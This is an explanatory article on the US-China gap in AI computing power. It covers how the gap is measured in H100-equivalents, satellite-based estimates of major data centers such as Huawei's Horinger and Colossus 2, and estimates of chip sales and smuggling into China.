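# The AI computing gap between the United States and China, and its effect on race pressure

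## What the compute gap is and how it is counted

The AI computing gap between the United States and China is the difference in the computing power, or "compute", that each country has for building and running artificial intelligence. The United States has several times as much as China. Published estimates of the ratio range from about 6 to 1 to about 25 to 1, and go as high as 49 to 1 under some assumptions. They differ mostly because they count different things. Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

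Much of the interest in the gap is in how it might affect the two countries' behavior. *Race pressure* is the incentive to develop AI faster, or with less care, because of what a rival might do. *Proliferation* is the spread of powerful models, or the means to build them, to more actors. Some argue that a widening gap makes both worse, because the country behind hurries and gives its models away to win users, while the country ahead hurries to make its advantage permanent. Others argue that a large lead eases both, because the leader can slow down for safety without losing first place and fewer actors hold the most powerful systems.

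Arguments for slowing down AI often rely on an estimate of the American lead in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, starts from a tenfold lead and estimates that concrete AI safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a think-tank commentary from September 2026, adds the condition that Washington must seriously pursue matching restraint from Beijing. Two months later, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The two figures can both be correct if they compare different quantities.

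### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. A product sold as one chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress, distinguishes two core parts of the package. These are the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which store data and send it to the logic die through thousands of short, dense connections. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so newer packages hold more than one. The Blackwell generation from Nvidia, the leading American designer, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

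Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips. A training cluster is a set of chips with network links fast enough for all of them to work together on one model. The links are a large part of the difficulty because the chips must keep exchanging results, and as a cluster grows, each chip spends more of its time waiting for data.

A data center is the site that houses the chips, along with their servers, power supply and cooling. It may hold one or more clusters, and some of its chips may never be used for training. One example is the site that the Chinese company Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that three of its AI buildings were operating by August 2026, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion. They had 170 megawatts of IT power, which is electricity for the servers alone, excluding cooling and other overheads. At full capacity,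 their chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ simple operations per second.

Developers use compute for research, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by adjusting them step by step as the model processes vast amounts of data. Research also uses compute, because testing a new method usually requires training a model with it. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a longer task. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that a lead in compute helps with all three, letting developers train better models, run a wider range of experiments, and answer more queries with more computation for each. It also notes that these uses reinforce one another, since once AI systems do part of the research, the compute used to run them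 also helps improve future models.

A chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can train a model. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. A chip can therefore be poor at training and good at serving users, which makes it hard to measure compute with one number.

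### Four gaps under one name

One way to measure the gap is to compare the largest data center in each country, which bears most directly on who can train the largest model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of Horinger, China's largest site, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, a ratio of about 14 to 1. A country that is far behind in total can still do well on this measure by putting a large share of its chips in one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made this argument when a leading American training run used about 100,000 chips. It said China had access to enough chips to match that, and so could reach "critical mass" despite its overall disadvantage. The argument weakens as training runs grow. The same paper expected a single frontier model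 to need millions of chips by 2030, and at that size a country's total supply starts to limit how many chips it can put in one place.

*Installed compute* is every AI chip physically located in a country, whoever uses it. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The ratio is about 7 to 1, close to Wang's figure.

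*Accessible compute* is what a country's companies can use, including what they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated China's accessible compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of the central estimate, about a million, is outside the country. ChinaTalk compared its total with a world stock of 20 million. American companies can use nearly all of the remainder. If they could use all of it, their advantage would be about 6 to 1.

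National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one company can put into its own models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind cannot use many of its parent's chips because Google rents them to other firms or needs them elsewhere. If ten million chips were divided evenly among ten American developers and two million evenly between two Chinese ones, the national gap would be 5 to 1, but each developer would have one million chips. Real figures for this comparison are scarce, since Epoch AI's data set began in the fall of 2026 with five American developers and no Chinese ones.

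A single contract can change some of these measures and not others. ChinaTalk's count of overseas compute includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud provider. If ByteDance rented another 50,000 chips there, China's accessible compute would rise by 50,000 chips, and so would ByteDance's. China's installed compute would not change, because the chips are in Malaysia, and neither would the size of the largest site in China. A count by owner would credit the chips to whichever company bought them, possibly an American one. Counting by owner gives China a lower share than either national count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

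The relevant measure of the gap depends on the claim. The compute at each country's largest site and best-supplied developer matters most for whether China might train a model to rival the best American one. The total compute each country can use for inference matters more for how many people and companies could run powerful models.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips is no use when one chip may be ten times as fast as another. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a fraction or multiple of the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022 and which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* chose as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

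H100e = number of chips × (the chip's rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's rated 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because major developers now widely use it for both training and inference. For older chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. "Rated" means the peak speed in the manufacturer's specifications, which *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists as about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times that speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

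Some analysts prefer to count in B300-equivalents (B300e), based on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. The formula is the same, except that it divides by the B300's speed instead of the H100's. The faster version of the B300 reaches about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one B300e equals about 2.5 H100e.

Take 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The Institute for Progress found that Nvidia's H200, whose rated speed is the same as the H100's, has about 32 percent more processing power than a 910C. One divided by 1.32 is 0.76, so each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e. (ChinaTalk's totals imply nearly the same value, 0.77.) The whole batch then comes to:

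100,000 × 0.76 = 76,000 H100e

76,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 30,000 B300e

All three numbers describe the same hardware. If a headline reports "100,000 chips" in both China and America, one country could still have three times as much computing power as the other.

The conversion also produces the ratio of 25 to 1. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. In H100e, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or roughly 25 to 1. This ratio compares one year's output of two companies, one of which sells to customers around the world, and does not measure any of the four gaps above. It is therefore a better guide to where the national totals are heading than to where they stand.

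### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures theoretical computing speed, and Epoch AI itself describes it as an imperfect proxy. Its most obvious omission is memory. The H100 and the H200 each count as exactly 1 H100e, but the H200 moves 4.8 terabytes per second between memory and logic, while the H100 moves 3.35. With a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the chip must read all of them once to write each new token (a word or part of a word). For a single user, an H100 can therefore produce at most about 48 tokens per second and an H200 about 69.

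The omission is larger for China. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit under the 2023 export rules, with weak arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. It also considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. A total in H100e therefore understates how much inference China can do with those chips.

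The H100e measure also leaves out the links between chips. Nvidia's H800, an earlier model for the Chinese market, counts as a full H100e because it has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. But its network connection is slower, so a large cluster of H800s would spend more time waiting for data. The measure also omits the many connections Huawei uses to make up for its weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips into one high-speed group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack.

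Clusters also run below their rated speed in practice, and how far below depends heavily on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" next to Nvidia's. To illustrate with hypothetical percentages, if the 76,000 H100e of Ascend chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed and real H100s ran at 40 percent, the Ascends would do the work of 57,000 H100s.

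The choice to measure chips by their 8-bit speed also affects the result. The B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the H100 and the Ascend 910C have no 4-bit mode. The Institute for Progress estimated that if China neither imported nor smuggled any chips, the American advantage in chips made during 2026 would be 21 to 1 at 8-bit speeds and 49 to 1 at 4-bit speeds. The 8-bit figure was the fairer one for training, because most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic when the report came out in December 2025.

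These errors do not reliably cancel out. H100e probably overstates China's capacity for training, because weak software and slow links reduce performance most in large clusters. The direction of the error is less certain for inference, where H100e is also becoming a less accurate measure of capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while rated 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

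## Measuring the largest sites from satellite images and public records

Companies seldom publish how many AI chips they have or where the chips are. Pilz and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using public documents to collect data on more than 500 large systems. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset and China had about 15 percent.

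The team mostly searched the web. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), they ran automated searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" (a GPU is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI), used a language model to pick out the systems the articles mentioned, and then looked up each one by hand. They also drew on existing lists of supercomputers. To qualify, a system generally needed at least 1 percent of the theoretical performance of the largest cluster known when the system started running.

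The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2025. Some companies' capacity was much easier to find than others'. The dataset included 43 percent of Meta's capacity but only 10 percent of that of Amazon's cloud business, and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Pilz and colleagues thought the overall distribution was still broadly representative. They estimated coverage for China at 10 to 20 percent as well, but the true ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on where each country falls in that range. If the dataset captured 20 percent of American compute and 10 percent of Chinese compute, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1. If those percentages were reversed, it would be 10 to 1.

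The Chinese entries were also harder for outsiders to check because Epoch AI removed the systems' names and rounded their figures to one significant digit. Chinese organizations had reportedly become less open after American think tanks wrote about them, and Epoch AI hoped to keep its public sources from disappearing.

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. Its *GPU clusters* page gives no reason and directs users to a newer database, AI Data Centers, which relies much more on satellite images. That database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). It now covers 99 sites (Epoch AI, *Data centers*), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* put its share at 46 percent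 on December 3, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to be outside, on the roof or beside the building. A satellite can photograph that equipment even if the owner publishes nothing. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a substation, although substations in China are often indoors.

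Huawei's Horinger campus shows how the method works. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started with commercial high-resolution satellite images of the campus's three zones. The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so Cottier and Bye used cooling equipment, rather than size alone, to judge which ones held AI chips. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it. The other two zones, West and South, each had two apparently complete buildings.

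The next step was to convert the cooling equipment into electrical power. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The conversion is then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. For the four Horinger buildings, the result was 286 megawatts.

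The model's results at other sites help show how far to trust such a number. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where another estimate was available, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

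Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook a different kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers. Its cooling-tower formula gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Dating the buildings and assigning the chips

A finished building may still be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor condensing above a cooling tower. They also looked for colored "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. Winter images of Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei showed snow in some fan openings. In *Alibaba Zhangbei*, Epoch AI inferred that those units were off, because warm air would have melted the snow.

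At Horinger, Epoch AI counts Building 1 as running from June 11, 2025, when some of its fans were moving. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 12, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 was running by August 18. These are the dates of useful satellite pictures, so a building may have started weeks or months earlier.

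The fourth building, Building 2, had shown no sign of operation. Its final construction filing was completed around September 23, according to a local government announcement. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers, so it expects the building to start operating in late December.

The 286 megawatts is what the cooling could support if every rack were full. Epoch AI reduces it using the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area, which is about 76 percent:

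286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This agrees with the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI expects to be in use once all four buildings are running. The three already running account for 170 megawatts. The occupancy rate is a weak point because it describes the whole district, and Huawei may fill its own buildings faster or more slowly than others do. If the three buildings were full, their estimated compute would be about a third higher.

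No satellite can see which chips are inside. Huawei designs its own, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of its sales over time and assumed that chips went into service four months after their sale. On that basis, Building 1 has a mix of Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the later buildings have only 910Cs. The three buildings together hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. At 0.76 H100e for each 910C, the larger group comes to:

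105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs add little, and Cottier and Bye estimate the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared the chip count with Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11 percent of them, which is plausible for one of the company's flagship sites. But the chip count relies on the same sales estimates, so this check cannot confirm them.

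### Horinger, Colossus 2 and two other Chinese sites

The evidence for Colossus 2 is much better because SpaceX described its chips in a filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches three phases in that filing to the construction visible in images: 110,000 Nvidia chips, then another 110,000, then at least 220,000 more. These 440,000 chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, total 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI also estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment and from its gas turbines, and both estimates were close to what the filing implied.

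Dividing 1.1 million by 81,000 gives the ratio of about 14 to 1 that Cottier and Bye report. Using the ends of the Horinger interval gives a range from 8 to 1 to 31 to 1. Colossus 2 has since grown, and by the end of November Epoch AI's estimate was 1.475 million H100e, or 18 times Horinger's. The ratio will fall back to about 14 to 1 if Horinger's Building 2 starts on schedule and Colossus 2 stays the same size.

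Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's major data center hubs and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is a Huawei site in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Chang and Li report in *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* that Huawei and China's three big state telecom companies jointly run a computing hub there. The other is a campus in Inner Mongolia built by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100e, which is about one and a half times Horinger's and a twelfth of Colossus 2's.

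| Site | IT power (MW) | Estimated compute (H100e) | IT power per H100e (kW) | Assumed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.8 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 | Nvidia H20 |

Colossus 2 has about 7 times as much IT power as Horinger but 18 times as much compute, because its chips perform more computation per watt. Companies usually announce the size of data centers in megawatts or gigawatts, but comparing them that way understates the gap in compute.

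The last column matters a lot. In June 2026, Epoch AI's table listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. The July entry lists 32,000 because Epoch AI assumes the site uses H20s, which do little arithmetic for the power they use. The type and owner of the chips at VNET's campus are also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks they may belong to ByteDance but labels this speculative, and it infers the chip type from what was available. If the racks held H20s, the same 221 megawatts would come to only about 42,000 H100e, and VNET's site would have less computing capacity than Horinger.

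### The record for one site, and projections to 2028

Epoch AI found that the world record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The estimate comes from only ten record-holding data points, each uncertain in size and date. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within plausible errors, most of the growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips are more efficient.

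Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the world record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached the same level two years later. VNET's campus was closer to the frontier. It reached 123,000 H100e in December 2025, a level the world record had passed by February 2025.

In June, Epoch AI projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth in the largest site's computing capacity would then return to its earlier trend, with a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaching about 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, reaching about 3.7 million in January 2028. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

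Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth AI building should open. That building would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes it will use a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT, which counts as about half an H100. VNET's campus could reach 388,000 H100e by late 2027 or early 2028.

Hyperion is projected to have about 26 times Horinger's capacity but only 10 times VNET's, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese sites might stay roughly the same. The projections are probably less complete for China, because American developers file permits and financial documents before construction begins, and similar Chinese documents are harder to find. A large data center can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a Chinese site that nobody has noticed yet could be running before the end of 2028. One report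 suggests that Horinger might grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this and leaves it out of the projection.

### Hidden sites and linked sites

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States. Horinger, VNET's campus and Zhangbei, the known Chinese sites, together have 236,000 H100e. That is about 13 percent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's central estimate implies are inside China, so the remainder could easily fill another large site.

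Huawei's sales set a rough limit on how large a hidden site could be. If VNET's campus uses 910Cs, it needs about 162,000 of them. Subtracting these and Horinger's 105,000 from the 907,000 sold by March 2026 leaves 640,000 chips, or about 490,000 H100e. A single undiscovered campus with all of these chips would have a third of Colossus 2's capacity. At Horinger's efficiency, it would need about a gigawatt of IT power and six times as much cooling equipment as Horinger, which would make it easier to find by satellite. Chips sold since March would raise the limit, as would legally imported or smuggled Nvidia chips. Still, China is very unlikely to have an undiscovered site as large as Colossus 2, though one two or three times as large as VNET's is harder to rule out.

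Smaller sites are easier to miss, particularly those below 100 megawatts, and so are buildings with no obvious external cooling. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips without visible fans. If a Chinese company used a similar design, the step that removed Horinger's North zone would also remove the company's buildings. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. These omissions affect estimates of national totals more than comparisons of the largest sites.

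The largest data center may also not be the largest training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same chip owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, even if no network connects them. The three users of Colossus 2 are SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so perhaps no single developer trains on all of it. Horinger probably serves many customers too.

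A developer could also train one model across several campuses. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon so far, though developers have demonstrated it on a smaller scale. Linking Horinger to VNET's campus, also in Inner Mongolia, would give about 204,000 H100e and reduce Colossus 2's lead to 7 to 1. But American companies could link their sites too, and they have many more large ones. Linking would help China most if the training run that mattered needed a fixed amount of computing power, slightly more than any one Chinese site could provide.

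Chinese developers do not yet appear to need a site as large as Horinger to train one model. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, less than half the number at Horinger. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

### Announced capacity that is not yet running

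Announcements and press reports give some much larger figures. On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data center that used only domestic chips. Z.AI's shares rose 37 percent (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). At one gigawatt, the site would have nearly six times the IT power in use at Horinger and be close to Colossus 2.

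Bloomberg's report on Z.ai's gigawatt data center relied on one unnamed person, who said that only part of the site was running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. The source did not name the chip supplier, though Z.ai's earlier work suggests that it was Huawei. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) repeated the report without independently confirming it. Both articles also mention several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, a far smaller scale than a gigawatt implies.

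Horinger, which uses about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, offers a way to check the claim. At that rate, a full gigawatt of IT power would need around 660,000 similar chips, or more than 70 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. If the gigawatt included cooling and other overheads, the site would still need about 475,000 chips. Z.AI might have finished the power supply and the buildings, but it is hard to see how it could have obtained enough chips to fill them. Until someone counts the cooling units and confirms that they are running, the gigawatt is best read as the capacity the site may eventually have.

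DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 Huawei chips, but an order specifies neither a site nor a start date. If the chips were all 910Cs, they would amount to about 122,000 H100e, nearly the same as VNET's campus, and would need about 240 megawatts. If they were all 950DTs, they would amount to about 78,000 H100e. The order would add to the largest-site measure only if DeepSeek put the chips in one place, and only after they were delivered and installed. DeepSeek could instead spread them over several sites or use most of them to serve customers.

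Other announcements are further from being working data centers. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, approved large sites as part of a plan for 39 data centers with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The approval did not give the builders a legal way to buy the chips. In July 2026, the computer maker Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described as China's first domestically produced AI supercluster with 100,000 cards, the boards that hold AI chips. The exhibit was a wall of server racks at a Shanghai trade fair, which is evidence that Sugon has a design to sell but not that 100,000 cards are running together anywhere.

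## Counting chips from sales, customs records and smuggling cases

Epoch AI's database of data centers covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so analysts need another way to estimate national totals. One is to count chips using sales records and customs records, which exist for most chips that cross a border. These records work well for the United States. For China, they miss an unknown number of chips that arrived in violation of export controls, and analysts have to estimate that number separately.

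### From company earnings to chip owners

Epoch AI starts with what chip companies tell their investors. It divides the revenue from one type of chip by the chip's average price to get the number sold, then multiplies by the chip's H100e rating to get the compute. If a company earned $3 billion from a chip that costs $30,000 and counts as 2.5 H100e, it sold 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100e. Companies seldom break down their revenue by type of chip, so Epoch AI fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports.

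The results are most reliable for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chips. They are least reliable for the chips that Amazon designs. Most of the 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The count covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI compute. It omits smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so it somewhat understates China's total.

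Timing is another source of error. A chip company usually records a sale when it delivers the chips to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips may then take months to start working in a data center. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a three-month delay would make the stock of sold chips about a quarter larger than the stock in operation. The delay probably inflates the American figure more than the Chinese one, because China's share of the total has been falling.

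Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chips to owners using sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Google alone held about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, or about 1.1 million H100e, so Google had more than four times as much recorded compute as all of them together.

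Not all of this compute goes into frontier AI. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and all five companies except Meta rent chips to other firms. The 71 percent also isn't America's share of the world's compute, because some of these companies' data centers are abroad and other American companies own chips too.

For China, Epoch AI infers ownership largely from the type of chip. Nvidia's H20 and H800 and AMD's MI308X were made for the Chinese market, so Epoch counts nearly all of them as Chinese-owned, along with nearly all of Huawei's chips. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of rated compute because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened its rules on the H20.

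The recorded Chinese total is small. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its owner data, which had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e (*Changelog*, 2026). That was nearly as much as all the compute then attributed to Chinese companies. Removing it barely changed China's share.

### From customs records to countries

Customs records can show where chips went, whoever owns them. In principle, the calculation for each country is:

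installed compute = domestic production + imports − exports

The shares of 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China come from an October 2026 explorer that combines customs and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also gives these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) also tracks monthly AI-related imports and pairs them with data on computing clusters. It treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because little information is public.

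Customs officers record the value of each shipment under a broad product category. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. If they were all AI servers, the March 2025 exports would contain about 60,000 chips, at about $31,000 per chip (a typical server price divided by the number of chips inside). But "computer systems" also includes ordinary computers, and the export figure alone doesn't show how many of the servers stayed in Malaysia.

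Smuggling explains part of the difference between China's 5 percent in the owner data and its 10 percent in the customs data. The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to the owner data later, on April 30, 2026. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world total, which would bring China to nearly 9 percent. That is close to 10 percent, given the errors in both methods and the different periods they cover.

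### Alleged diversions and the detection rate

If a company in Singapore buys an Nvidia chip that later ends up in Shanghai, Nvidia's accounts still record it as a sale to Singapore. The chip is counted in the world total, but under the wrong country. Nobody can correct this from sales data alone, and the people who know how many chips reached China this way have good reason not to disclose it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate chip smuggling into China. It estimates the total in two ways, first from the chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China and then from the sellers who offered such chips inside the country. It counts only hardware that physically entered China, and excludes foreign compute that Chinese companies rent, which is generally legal.

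The first side starts with a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. It lists 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent in compute to 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for nearly 90 percent of that compute.

The largest smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. On March 19, 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder and two colleagues and accused them of conspiring to break the export controls (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*). The indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers went to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The specific amount alleged to have reached China is $510 million worth, all in April and May 2025, but the indictment also alleges that most of the intermediary's servers ended up there.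 Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes it as a $4.6 billion importer of Nvidia hardware whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only 86,000. The database counts the missing 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100e. This is weaker evidence than an indictment, since a chip missing from a Malaysian data center may not be in China, and Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

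The ten remaining cases add only about 30,000 H100e. They run from an alleged diversion of 10,000 chips down to a student with six.

To get from allegations to a total, Epoch AI makes two adjustments. It reduces the count for chips that may never have reached China, then increases it for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute = (alleged compute × share that reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

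Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time picking a random value for each input from a plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters most. Its median is about 25 percent, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60). A median result of 530,000 at 25 percent detection implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e reached China. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives very different answers:

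| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled compute through 2025 (H100e) | Share of all compute in China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 54% |
| 25% | 530,000 | 33% |
| 60% | 220,000 | 17% |
| 80% | 165,000 | 13% |

The last column assumes that China had 1.1 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling would be China's main source of AI compute at the lowest detection rate and a fairly minor one at the highest.

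There is little evidence for a 25 percent detection rate. Epoch AI drew on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to resemble these more than drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often find records of earlier deals. This is a sensible reason to expect a rate well above that of border seizures, but the rate could still plausibly be as low as 15 percent or as high as 50 percent.

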